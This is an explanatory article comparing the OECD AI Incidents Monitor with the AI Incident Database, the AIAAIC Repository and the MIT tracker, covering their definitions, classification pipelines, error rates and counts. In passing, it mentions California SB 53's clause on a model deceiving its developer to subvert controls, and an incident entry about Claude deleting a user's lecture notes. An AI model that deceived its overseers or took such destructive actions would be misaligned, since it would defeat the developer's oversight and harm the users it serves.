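# The OECD AI Incidents Monitor compared with the AI Incident Database and other trackers

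## Four trackers and what each counts as an incident

An AI incident tracker is a public record of events in which an artificial intelligence system harmed someone, or could have. The idea comes from older fields such as aviation and computer security. Aviation authorities have logged crashes and close calls for decades, and security researchers keep a shared list of software flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system (CVE), which gives each flaw a single identifier. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* says both inspired the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known trackers. These records are meant to help people who build or regulate a technology repeat fewer of its failures.

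Unlike aviation, which has a settled definition of an accident, AI has no settled definition of an incident. The people behind each tracker have chosen their own, and their counts depend on that choice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) discusses four trackers: the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The first three collect incidents, while the MIT tracker reclassifies the AI Incident Database's records.

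### Who runs them

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) has the largest headline count of the four trackers. It belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states. An OECD expert group on AI incidents started AIM and develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. It opened in beta as the AI Incidents Monitor around the end of October 2023. The OECD announced it in the same week as a background paper on incident definitions, dated 27 October (OECD, 2023). The OECD said the monitor was meant to give policymakers real-time evidence and lay the groundwork for a common way of reporting incidents.

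AIM finds its cases by classifying news coverage automatically. Outsiders cannot submit cases yet, though the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a public submission process as in development. At the start of December 2026, AIM listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, and its home page was still labeled "beta".

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit whose executive director is the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor. It opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and people who are unsure whether an event qualifies are encouraged on the database's *About* page to submit it anyway. In practice, most contributions come from a handful of people. The same page lists Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93.

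The AI Incident Database held a little over 300 incidents two years after its launch. By mid-November 2026, its front page showed an incident numbered 1828. The number of live records may be slightly lower, because editors retire an ID when two records turn out to describe the same event.

The AIAAIC repository, whose name stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", is the oldest of the four. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to *AIAAIC Repository*, its entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. It is now an open public-interest resource, independent of government and industry. Anyone willing to give a real name and links to trustworthy sources can propose an entry, which AIAAIC's reviewers then check against their criteria. The front page of AIAAIC's public spreadsheet doesn't give the total number of entries.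 An undated passage from the repository's website, which appears in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, puts the total at more than 1,000 incidents and controversies, which is useful only as a lower bound.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative created the MIT AI Incident Tracker (the MIT Tracker) because its staff thought existing databases were structured inconsistently, which made them harder to use in policymaking. The tracker uses a large language model to read AIID reports and classify each incident by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covers 1,600 incidents. The AIID reached that number with the records its editors added between May and July 2026, so the MIT Tracker's copy of the data is unlikely to predate mid-2026. By November, it was about 200 incidents behind the AIID.

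The MIT Tracker's team passes new incident reports to the AIID for review, so any incident the AIID's editors reject or overlook is also missing from the MIT Tracker. Agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation, and adding their totals would count the same events twice.

### The definitions

The OECD settled its terms in May 2024. An AI incident, as defined by Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

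- injury or other damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, which in some countries takes in the financial system and elections;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights (hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation belong here);
- harm to property, communities or the environment (financial loss and damage to a company's reputation belong here).

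"Use" covers deliberate misuse and uses the developer never intended. Harm can also occur before deployment, for instance when a developer infringes copyright by training on protected material.

An AI hazard is a case where an AI system "could plausibly lead to" the same four harms but has not yet done so. Perset and Aranda include both near misses, which are events that could have become incidents, and any AI-related risk that could lead to an incident. They also define a serious incident, which covers deaths and similarly severe harm, and a disaster, which strains a community's ability to cope.

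The AIID's current definition is in the second version of its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), dated 1 October 2026. The guide defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is implicated. Editors decide whether a system is implicated by applying a but-for test, which asks whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The system need not be the main cause, or even defective.

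An event counts as a near harm here only if the AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something outside the system broke the chain. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

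An AI issue ranks below an incident and is an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The editors created the category for reports they could not accept as incidents but were reluctant to discard. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of at least nine reports about Israeli facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, which sat in a queue because nobody had yet documented a misidentification. One could argue that the system's mere existence violated people's rights, or that the human-run checkpoint would impose much the same harm without it, in which case the but-for test fails. Filing the reports as issues kept them on record without deciding whether they described an incident.

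The OECD's "hazard" and the AIID's "issue" overlap but are not the same. The OECD classes a near miss as a hazard, while the AIID classes it as an incident. "Incidents" are therefore not directly comparable across the two, because the AIID's category includes some close calls and the OECD's excludes them.

AIAAIC defines an incident differently. In the definition quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, an incident is something sudden that comes to public notice as a crisis, emergency, loss or disruption and "causes or potentially causes harm". This is the language of crisis management, which fits a project that began by studying reputations. An entry can also be a controversy rather than an incident, and the submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, invites both on the same terms. According to the form, AIAAIC is particularly interested in demonstrable harm,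 and equally in cases where real or perceived secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. "Issue" on this form means a topic, such as privacy or surveillance, so it does not correspond to the AIID's "issue".

The MIT Tracker has no definition of its own. Its page sends readers to the AIID for one.

### Three differences that change the count

All three collections include potential harm, but they classify it differently. AIAAIC includes it in the definition of an incident. The AIID counts near harm as an incident and records mere risk separately. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but AIM's headline total of 19,533 includes hazards as well as incidents, so it is not the number of times AI has harmed someone. Six of 17 entries dated 1 December 2026 near the top of AIM's list were hazards, as were eight of the 17 at the top in mid-September. These samples are too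 small to tell how common hazards are in the full collection.

The AIID and OECD definitions also differ in how they treat unproven claims. The AIID's definition includes allegations, and Atherton and McGregor state that the database does not independently adjudicate every claim. Many of the record titles listed in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". The OECD's definition requires that the AI system lead to harm and does not mention allegations.

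In practice, AIM also labels alleged harms as incidents, so it differs little from the AIID on this point. When parents in eight US states sued Google over its Gemini tools in schools, AIM labelled the event an incident, and its automatically generated reasoning referred to "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)". It gave the same label to New Mexico's lawsuit against xAI over sexual images of children. The OECD says it does not independently verify the third-party information in AIM. Both collections therefore contain unproven claims, but only the AIID marks them as unproven in the title.

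The last difference is which systems each tracker covers. The OECD's definition of an AI system requires it to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. AIAAIC covers algorithms and automation generally, as does *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), a classification that AIAAIC's representative Charlie Pownall helped to write. If a benefits office cut off payments using a fixed formula, the case would probably qualify for AIAAIC but not for the OECD. The AIID falls somewhere between. Its founders doubted that anyone could draw a clean line between algorithms and AI, so it adds to its rules case by case. Its list of typical incidents includes a trading algorithm that set off a market crash.

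AIM can also be looser about AI involvement than the OECD's wording suggests. One of its incidents from 1 December 2026 concerns farmland lost to data centres in the United States, along with polluted water and more expensive electricity for farmers. Those are real harms, but they came from the buildings that house AI rather than from a prediction or decision by an AI system.

### Four test cases

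The table applies the definitions to four situations. "Stated" means the tracker's published rules settle the case. "Observed" means AIM has labelled a real example. "Inferred" means the answer follows from the definition, but no rule addresses the case directly.

| Case | AIM | AIID | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank employee stops a voice-cloning scam | Hazard (inferred from a stated rule on near misses) | Incident, as near harm (stated) | Incident (inferred) |
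| A paper shows that an attack is possible in theory | Hazard (inferred) | Issue (stated) | Probably outside (inferred) |
| A chatbot goes offline for a few hours | Left out (inferred) | Outside scope (stated) | Possibly an incident (inferred) |
| An official warns of AI threats | Hazard (observed) | Not an incident, at most an issue (inferred) | Outside, unless a controversy follows (inferred) |

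The MIT Tracker, which takes only incidents from the AIID, should contain the scam and none of the others. That too is an inference.

**The stopped scam** counts as near harm, provided that someone has documented both the chain of events and the intervention. Atherton and McGregor use almost exactly this example, in which a bank employee steps in as the victim is about to transfer the money. The AI Incident Database already includes a similar fraud attempt, Incident 1502, in which scammers reportedly used live deepfake video to impersonate the chief executive of the identity-verification company Veriff.

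Under the OECD's definitions, the same event is a near miss and therefore a hazard. AIM might still classify it as an incident on the grounds that cloning a voice without consent already violates somebody's rights. In September 2026, AIM classified deepfakes of a Mexican influencer on similar grounds, identifying the harm as the unauthorised use of his likeness. AIAAIC's phrase "potentially causes harm" would cover the scam if it became public.

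The AIID's rules also cover the theoretical attack, and class it as an issue because the paper demonstrates a danger that nobody has exploited. Under AIM's definition it would probably be a hazard, if the press covers the paper at all. In September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* labelled as a hazard a study that modelled language models as a "cognitive virus", which fits that definition. The same week, however, it labelled as an incident a demonstration by researchers that AI assistants could exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment to match voters with their ballots, on the grounds that the harm "is realized as the vulnerability has been demonstrated". By that logic nearly any working proof of concept is an incident. The AIID's guide excludes such demonstrations from incidents by default, unless they involve exploitation-related harm or a credible near harm outside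 the test. AIAAIC's definition requires a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, so an academic paper would rarely qualify.

The AIID's rules exclude an outage that leaves thousands of users temporarily unable to use a chatbot, unless someone documents a consequential harm. AIM should also exclude it, because an outage alone causes none of the OECD's four harms. Both trackers would include the outage if it stopped a hospital from working or cost businesses money. AIAAIC's decision is harder to predict. Its reviewers could accept the outage, because it is a sudden public disruption and the "potentially causes harm" standard is easy to meet.

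AIM lists some official warnings about AI under the label "AI Hazard". One, listed on 14 September 2026, came from Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, who warned that foreign actors were using generative AI and deepfakes for espionage and disinformation. AIM's explanation for the label was that "no actual harm or incident is reported as having occurred yet". Its entries for 1 December give the same label to warnings from Denmark's central bank and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority.

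By default, the AIID's guide excludes forecasts and speculative scenarios without an event, and a general risk or trend is not enough for inclusion. The guide does not specifically mention officials' warnings, but an editor might keep one as an issue if it described a definite danger. AIAAIC would presumably require an event first, even if it was only a public dispute about the warning.

### Why draw the line narrowly, or broadly

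A narrow definition of an incident can support a legal duty to report. Sidhu and colleagues describe Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as requiring notification of a "serious incident" within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days in other cases. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, gives developers fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company needs to know whether an event has triggered such a deadline, so it would be hard to base the duty on the AIID's definition, which a credible newspaper allegation of a near harm is enough to meet.

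A narrow definition of an incident can include events in which nobody is hurt. For example, one clause of SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The clause is usable as law because it describes the event so closely.

The argument for a broad definition of "incident" is that problems appear before they cause harm. In aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew puts out at once is an "incident", and it becomes an "accident" if it burns someone. Partnership on AI credits decades of improvements prompted by incidents with an eightyfold fall in deaths since 1970. Investigators who studied only accidents would have had far less to learn from. McGregor and colleagues make a similar argument from software security, that nobody should wait for a break-in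 before fixing a known flaw. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

A single reporting system can combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. In American aviation, accidents must always be reported, while reporting lesser incidents is voluntary unless an authority demands it. McGregor and colleagues expect AI rules to make a similar distinction. They also see a practical advantage in a lower category that does not presume an incident occurred, because a company can disclose first and argue about the classification afterwards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise treats mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and near-miss reporting as separate design choices.

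The drawback of this breadth is that AIM also counts predictions of trouble and articles about them. Unlike near misses, these don't require anything to have happened, and there are more of them whenever AI is in the news. AIM's hazards for 1 December 2026 include a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. Those for 12 September include the news that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to slow down AI development for safety.

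## Automated news classification and human editing

Language models build AIM's entries, and human editors build those of the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository. The MIT Tracker combines the two approaches.

### How AIM builds an entry

AIM starts with Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Event Registry groups articles about the same event into clusters, called news events, and tags them with concepts. According to the OECD, AIM retrieves only news events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". AIM therefore misses even serious harm from an automated decision if the news event has no such tag.

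About 1,000 tagged events a day reach the classifiers. First, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and filters out those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the remaining events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. GPT-4o receives only the events that GPT-4o mini passes on, so it can't recover an incident that the smaller model wrongly discarded.

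The same two models then classify each article about the event, this time using the article's own content. The event takes the most common label among its articles. In the OECD's example, the models first label an event with three articles as an incident. If they then label two of the articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. If they label none of the articles as an incident or a hazard, AIM drops the event.

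This vote should catch cases where Event Registry's summary was misleading. But it is weaker than three independent opinions, because newspapers often run the same agency story and the same models process every copy. The OECD doesn't explain how it breaks ties, which must be common for events with only two articles.

Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary for each event and fills in fields such as the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country. It works from the event's top three articles, each from a different outlet, with outlets ranked by their standing in their own country. It does this when AIM adds the entry, so a correction that the press publishes a month later would not normally appear in the summary.

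The last step checks for duplicates. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. It compares embeddings $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity, $\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\|b\|}$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower otherwise. For each new event, AIM finds the ten existing entries with the closest summaries and uses o3-mini to determine whether any of them belongs with the new one. If none does, AIM creates a new entry.

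The pipeline runs daily on events that are one to four days old. AIM keeps adding articles to an event's entry for four days after the event. The OECD chose this window to cover the peak of media attention, and it warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

The OECD gives conflicting figures for how many incidents or hazards the process produces, an average of around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. AIM's growth fits the higher figure better. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor held 14,530 entries around May 2026. By the start of December it held about 5,000 more, an increase of roughly 25 a day, although relabelling of old entries could also have changed the total.

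The OECD has used this method since November 2024. Before that, AIM relied on a classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model trained on labelled examples. The OECD is relabelling the earlier entries with the new method. Until it finishes, differences between AIM's figures from before and after November 2024 partly reflect the change of classifier.

### AIM's unknown error rate

The OECD's methodology page gives no error rate for the current pipeline, and the only figures in the OECD's documentation are for the old one. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports 89% precision and 90% recall for incident detection. Precision is the share of the classifier's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of real incidents that it found.

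Those high numbers come from a test on a few hundred examples, each a sentence rather than a news event. The classifier had to decide whether the sentence described an AI incident involving two named things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot system. It did much worse at describing the harm, putting the severity in the right category 76% of the time and the type of harm only 57% of the time. These results don't apply to the current models.

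Errors matter more for AIM than for a database built from submissions, because nearly everything AIM examines is irrelevant. Suppose that 20 of a day's 1,000 events are real incidents or hazards, and that a classifier finds 18 of them. If it also wrongly accepts 2% of the other 980, it adds about 20 false ones, and about half of the day's list is wrong. These numbers are invented, and AIM's article vote gives it a second chance to remove false positives, so its actual results could be far better, but outsiders can't tell without a published test.

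There is some evidence that unsuitable entries get through. Mengesha and colleagues searched both AIM and the AIID for cases of chatbots and self-harm, and found many more duplicates and composite narratives in AIM. Composite narratives are articles about a pattern or several cases, such as a feature on how chatbots respond to suicidal users. The researchers attribute the difference to AIM's sourcing method. Their team includes Sean McGregor of the AIID and Simon Mylius, who built the MIT Tracker's classification tool, so they have a stake in the comparison. But the OECD's warning about late articles is consistent with their finding.

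### How the AIID's editors decide

The AIID relies on people to submit incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors find incidents passively, by coming across an article that describes one. Some run keyword alerts and searches, or use language models and Google Translate to find cases in other languages. The submissions therefore mostly reflect what a fairly small group of people happened to read.

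A submission begins as a report, meaning one source document. The contributor enters its address, title, author, dates and full text in a web form. An editor then decides whether the report supports an incident. Under the October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor, the editor asks five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the source identify an AI system? The exact model can remain unknown.
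3. Did the AI help to produce the harm?
4. Was there harm or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The third question excludes many stories that involve AI only incidentally. If a company's AI programme exposes employee data because someone set the access controls badly, the leak is excluded, since no AI component caused it. The answer to the fourth depends on what people did with an output. An invented legal citation counts as an incident if a lawyer files it in court, but normally not if the lawyer catches it in a private draft.

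If the answer to all five is yes, the editor still has to decide whether the event is new. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to search the existing incidents first, using terms such as likely company names, locations and case names. A new source about a known event becomes another report on the existing incident, even if it adds victims or corrects figures. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and each incident had between one and 58 reports, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

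A separate event can be a "variant" of a known one if the same system caused a similar harm in a similar way. Editors may also record a large disinformation campaign as one incident and a single deepfake from it as another, if each record is useful on its own. These choices affect the number of incidents, and sensible editors could make them differently.

The guide also governs wording. An editor writes "allegedly" or "reportedly" when the source is a pending lawsuit, and keeps the qualifier after a settlement in which nobody admitted fault. If a court finds a violation, the editor can state the finding directly. When later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, the editor may have to reclassify or remove the record.

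AIID editors also use AI tools. Atherton and McGregor warn them against trusting generated summaries or automatically fetched text, and require them to open the source before relying on any citation, quotation or date that an AI tool produced. The AIID therefore differs from AIM in that a person is supposed to check the material before it becomes an incident.

Some cases remain hard even for human editors. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, given that many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The AIID has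 a single record for it.

Paeth and colleagues also found that people who label incidents by hand still disagree, though less, after repeated work on the definitions and examples. Some of the disagreement remains because the labellers have different cultural and personal experiences.

The AIAAIC Repository works much like the AIID. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the two and found that neither offers an incentive for reporting. Submitters use the AIAAIC form to describe what happened, when and where, which system was involved, who developed or used it, and the actual or potential impact. AIAAIC promises to handle reports in strict confidence, which may matter to an employee who has to give a real name.

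### A harm in March and a lawsuit in September

The difference between the two methods is easiest to see when a case returns to the news. Suppose a newspaper reports in March that a man went to hospital after following a chatbot's advice about his medication, and in September he sues the chatbot's developer.

In March, Event Registry groups the coverage into a news event and tags it. AIM's models label the event an incident, o3-mini writes a summary of the man and the bad advice, and AIM creates an entry. Four days later, AIM stops collecting articles for it.

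In September the lawsuit leads to new articles, which Event Registry groups into a new event. AIM's models will probably classify this as an incident too, as they did when New Mexico sued xAI, because the articles describe an alleged harm. The new summary is based on the September articles, so it may be mostly about the court, the developer and the damages. AIM will create a second entry if its duplicate check doesn't find the March summary among the ten closest, which is quite possible in a collection of more than 19,000 entries that includes many other lawsuits. It will also create one if the March entry is among the ten but o3-mini classifies the lawsuit as a separate matter.

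The check might work, since the OECD describes no limit on how old a matching entry can be. But the OECD itself expects that late articles will not be matched correctly. Mengesha and colleagues think this has a real effect on AIM's counts, because articles about an incident often appear months or years later.

At the AIID, somebody submits the March article, and an editor creates an incident dated to the day the harm occurred. When somebody submits the September story about the lawsuit, the editor should find the existing incident and attach the story to it. The editor can still use the story to improve the record, for instance by adding the name of the model involved. Atherton and McGregor say explicitly that a later lawsuit does not by itself create a second incident. They give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, where a regulator's later notice about the obstruction belongs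 in the original record.

The AIID can also fail here. An editor may overlook the March record and create a duplicate, which a later editor has to merge. If nobody submits the March article, the man's injury enters the database only when he sues. The editor should still use the date of the injury if the court papers give it, and otherwise use the date of the lawsuit.

The AIAAIC form has a question about when an incident or controversy happened or escalated, which suggests that a lawsuit could count as a later stage of the same entry. It is unclear how AIAAIC's reviewers would handle this case.

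### Human records with automated labels

The AIID's editors can keep up with incoming reports more easily than labellers can classify every incident in detail. Paeth and colleagues report that by 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents, but human labellers had applied its harm taxonomy (a fixed set of categories) to only 214 and its taxonomy of technical failures to 188. The MIT Tracker uses a language model for this labelling.

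The tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) sends the AIID's reports on an incident to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which summarises them, lists the harms and assigns categories of risk and cause. In a second request, the model rates the severity of the harm in ten areas, such as physical injury and financial loss. It receives only the structured list of harms for this step, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to misclassifications. The tool stores a short justification for every label so that people can trace mistakes.

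Spot-checks suggested that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from what a human would have given. Mylius advised readers to treat any trends in the data as illustrative until further testing.

Further testing so far consists of a pilot study, reported in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on 10 incidents and labelled the incidents under five taxonomies: the severity of the harm, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, the cause, the broad domain of risk and the narrower subdomain. They then discussed their disagreements and chose consensus labels. Eight models, including the one the tracker was using at the time, Sonnet 4, labelled the same incidents.

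For the two taxonomies whose categories have an order, MIT measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one rater chose category $i$ while the other chose $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. Squaring the gap makes a three-step disagreement count nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative score means agreement worse than chance.

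The two humans' agreement score was only 0.31 on severity, which is "fair" on the usual scale, and 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels, which is "moderate". Four of the eight models (Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) had negative scores against the consensus on the risk levels. On the other taxonomies, the models mostly scored near or above the human baseline.

MIT then tried to fix the instructions for the risk levels. Its staff used the model Opus 4.6 to review the models' reasoning, especially where their answers differed from the humans', and to propose five clarifications. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy.

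The improved score is encouraging but expected, because the clarifications to the instructions came from errors on the same 10 incidents used to measure it. The clarifications may capture something general about the AI Act, or they may just fit the sample. MIT plans a larger study with incidents held back for checking, which should resolve the question.

The human baseline is also easier to beat than it seems. It measures how well the two reviewers agreed before discussing their answers, whereas the models are scored against the consensus the reviewers reached afterward, which presumably contains fewer individual mistakes. A reviewer's first answers would probably match that consensus better than they match the other reviewer's first answers. A score above 0.31 on severity is therefore weak evidence that a model labels as well as a person.

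With 10 incidents, one changed label moves a simple agreement score by 10 percentage points, and MIT treats gaps of one or two incidents as noise. The pilot can expose serious problems, such as the one with the original instructions for the AI Act's risk levels, and help choose which models to test further, but it can't establish an error rate for the tracker's 1,600 incidents. Perhaps its most useful finding is the low agreement among humans on severity, which suggests that charts of "severe" incidents would be unreliable whether people or models did the labelling.

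### Speed and scale against checking

AIM is much faster than the AIID. It can list an event within days without waiting for anyone to submit it, and at 25 entries a day, it adds as many in about ten weeks as the AIID has collected since its launch. No small group of editors could read 1,000 news events a day. AIM is the better tool for finding out what the press reported about AI harms last week, and a few false entries won't matter much for that purpose.

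Automation doesn't guarantee consistent classification, because a model can label the same incident differently even when its written instructions stay the same. When MIT ran each model three times on each incident, Haiku 4.5 gave consistent labels only 69% of the time on average, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6. The OECD has published no such figure for the models in AIM.

The AIID's main advantage is that its editors can connect a new story to an old event and revise the record when the facts change. Anyone counting distinct events needs this. However, this work takes a lot of human attention, and the AIID's guide gives no error rate for the editors' decisions. Its rules are defaults that editors can depart from, so the quality of a record depends on who handled it and how carefully.

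The OECD could remove much of the uncertainty about AIM by having people label a random sample of events and publishing how often the models were right. The sample would have to include events that AIM rejected, because checking only published entries would reveal false alarms but not misses. It would also have to be fairly large: if one in 200 rejected events had been rejected wrongly, a check of 1,000 would find only about five.

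## What the trackers cover and why their counts differ

The AIID recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI from a Stanford University institute. AIM recorded 435 in January 2026, a peak month. At its six-month average of 326 a month, AIM would record about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the AIID's total for 2025.

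Hazards don't explain the gap. Stanford HAI's link to AIM's data selects only entries labelled "AI incident", so the 435 excludes hazards. It may still include cases where nobody was harmed, because AIM's models don't always follow the OECD's definitions. In December 2026, AIM listed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, even though bank staff spotted an AI-generated photo and stopped an 81-year-old man from paying. The case should have been labelled a hazard because the harm, according to the generated explanation, "was narrowly averted".

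The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) combines hazards with incidents, so its results aren't directly comparable with the Index's. It sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme whose share is "declining" may still have had more incidents than before.

The two trackers also date their records differently. The AIID uses the date of the harm where it can, and its editors keep adding old cases. Of the 148 records Atherton lists as added between May and July 2026, at least 37 have 2025 dates. That batch alone has raised the 2025 total by about a tenth since the Index. AIM dates its entries by news coverage. One entry dated 9 November 2026 is about students in South Korea who used smart glasses to cheat in exams, though its own summary dates the cheating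 to 2023. AIM's monthly figure is therefore closer to the number of stories about AI harm that month than to the number of harms.

Some of those stories are duplicates. On 4 December 2026, AIM had two entries about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which the press attributed to fears that AI would break its encryption. Others cover many events. An entry from the same day is about AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. It adds one to the total, as does an entry about Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes.

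### Chatbots and self-harm

The closest direct comparison of AIM and the AIID is a case study by Mengesha and colleagues. They asked how often chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm when people in the US sought support for them. They then searched both collections for entries from 2024 and 2025 that matched every part of the question.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
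| AIID, full matches | 2 | 12 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| AIM, full matches | 8 | 77 |
| AIM, individual cases after clean-up | 1 | 3 |

For 2025, AIM had 77 matches and the AIID had 12, but AIM's included half as many individual cases. The AIID's matches were six individual cases, three safety tests that drew harmful replies from chatbots, and three composite narratives. AIM's were mostly reports of physical self-harm, the resulting lawsuits, and composite narratives. After the researchers removed the composites and duplicates, three cases remained, involving four people.

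The searches differed. For AIM, the researchers used the website's filters to select US events that involved chatbots or content generation and resulted in death, physical injury or psychological harm. They describe no such filters for the AIID. If AIM's models had given a relevant case the wrong country or type of harm, the filters would have excluded it. This could be one reason AIM produced so few individual cases, but it can't explain the drop from 77 to three, which happened after filtering.

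It is also unclear whether people or a language model screened the AIM entries. The researchers describe a language model's analysis of the downloaded entries, but say in the next paragraph that they used their language-model assessor only on the AIID. If people screened one collection and a model screened the other, that could explain some of the difference between 12 and 77. The counts of individual cases should be less affected, since the researchers seem to have inspected the matches themselves.

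The clean-up also changes the trend. Full matches rose almost tenfold in AIM and sixfold in the AIID, while individual cases tripled in both. The numbers are small, so the agreement may be chance, but anyone quoting AIM's raw entries would have reported a far steeper rise than either collection supports.

### Harm to workers

Incident counts can depend heavily on the search method. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found 600 incidents affecting workers in AIM and 57 in the AIID. Ledford had to build the two sets in different ways, so the figures don't show that AIM covers labour ten times as well.

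Ledford searched AIM for entries on the United States from January 2023 to August 2024 with "workers" as the "affected stakeholders". The search returned 600 entries, all given that label by AIM's software. They came from the classifier that the OECD replaced in November 2024. Of the 600, 35% were marked as future threats, compared with 25% in AIM as a whole, and excluding them leaves about 390.

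The AIID had no equivalent filter. Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents then in the database and searched their news reports for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace". The search found 126 incidents, and Ledford read the matching reports to decide which showed that AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk in the workplace. Ledford excluded speculative harms, management disputes at AI companies and problems with unemployment benefits, which left 57 incidents. The AIID may contain more such incidents, because Ledford didn't read those whose reports contained none of the search terms.

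The keywords worked poorly. "Scheduling" retrieved only six of the 57 incidents, though all six were about labour. "Compensation" retrieved 33, of which 11 were relevant, since the word also appears in stories about consumer settlements. Keyword searches are also difficult because an incident in the AIID can have many reports, and often only a few of them treat the event as a labour issue.

AIM's label was easier to use but vague, because it covered both people whose jobs AI might replace and people who build AI systems. Ledford also suspected that AIM over-represented entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had attracted heavy coverage. In that sector, 70% of the entries about workers were about future threats. Ledford concluded that neither tracker was detailed or reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers.

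AIM still mixes different kinds of evidence about jobs. In November 2026 it listed as incidents both 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas and a survey of American workers whose employers had replaced them with AI and later asked them back. It listed as a hazard a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years. The AIID has little on jobs. In Atherton's summer batch, five of 148 records fall under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms combined, compared with 27 under scams and impersonation.

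### Which harms never reach a tracker

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass to enter a public database. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise it as a failure of AI. Someone must make a record that survives, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition.

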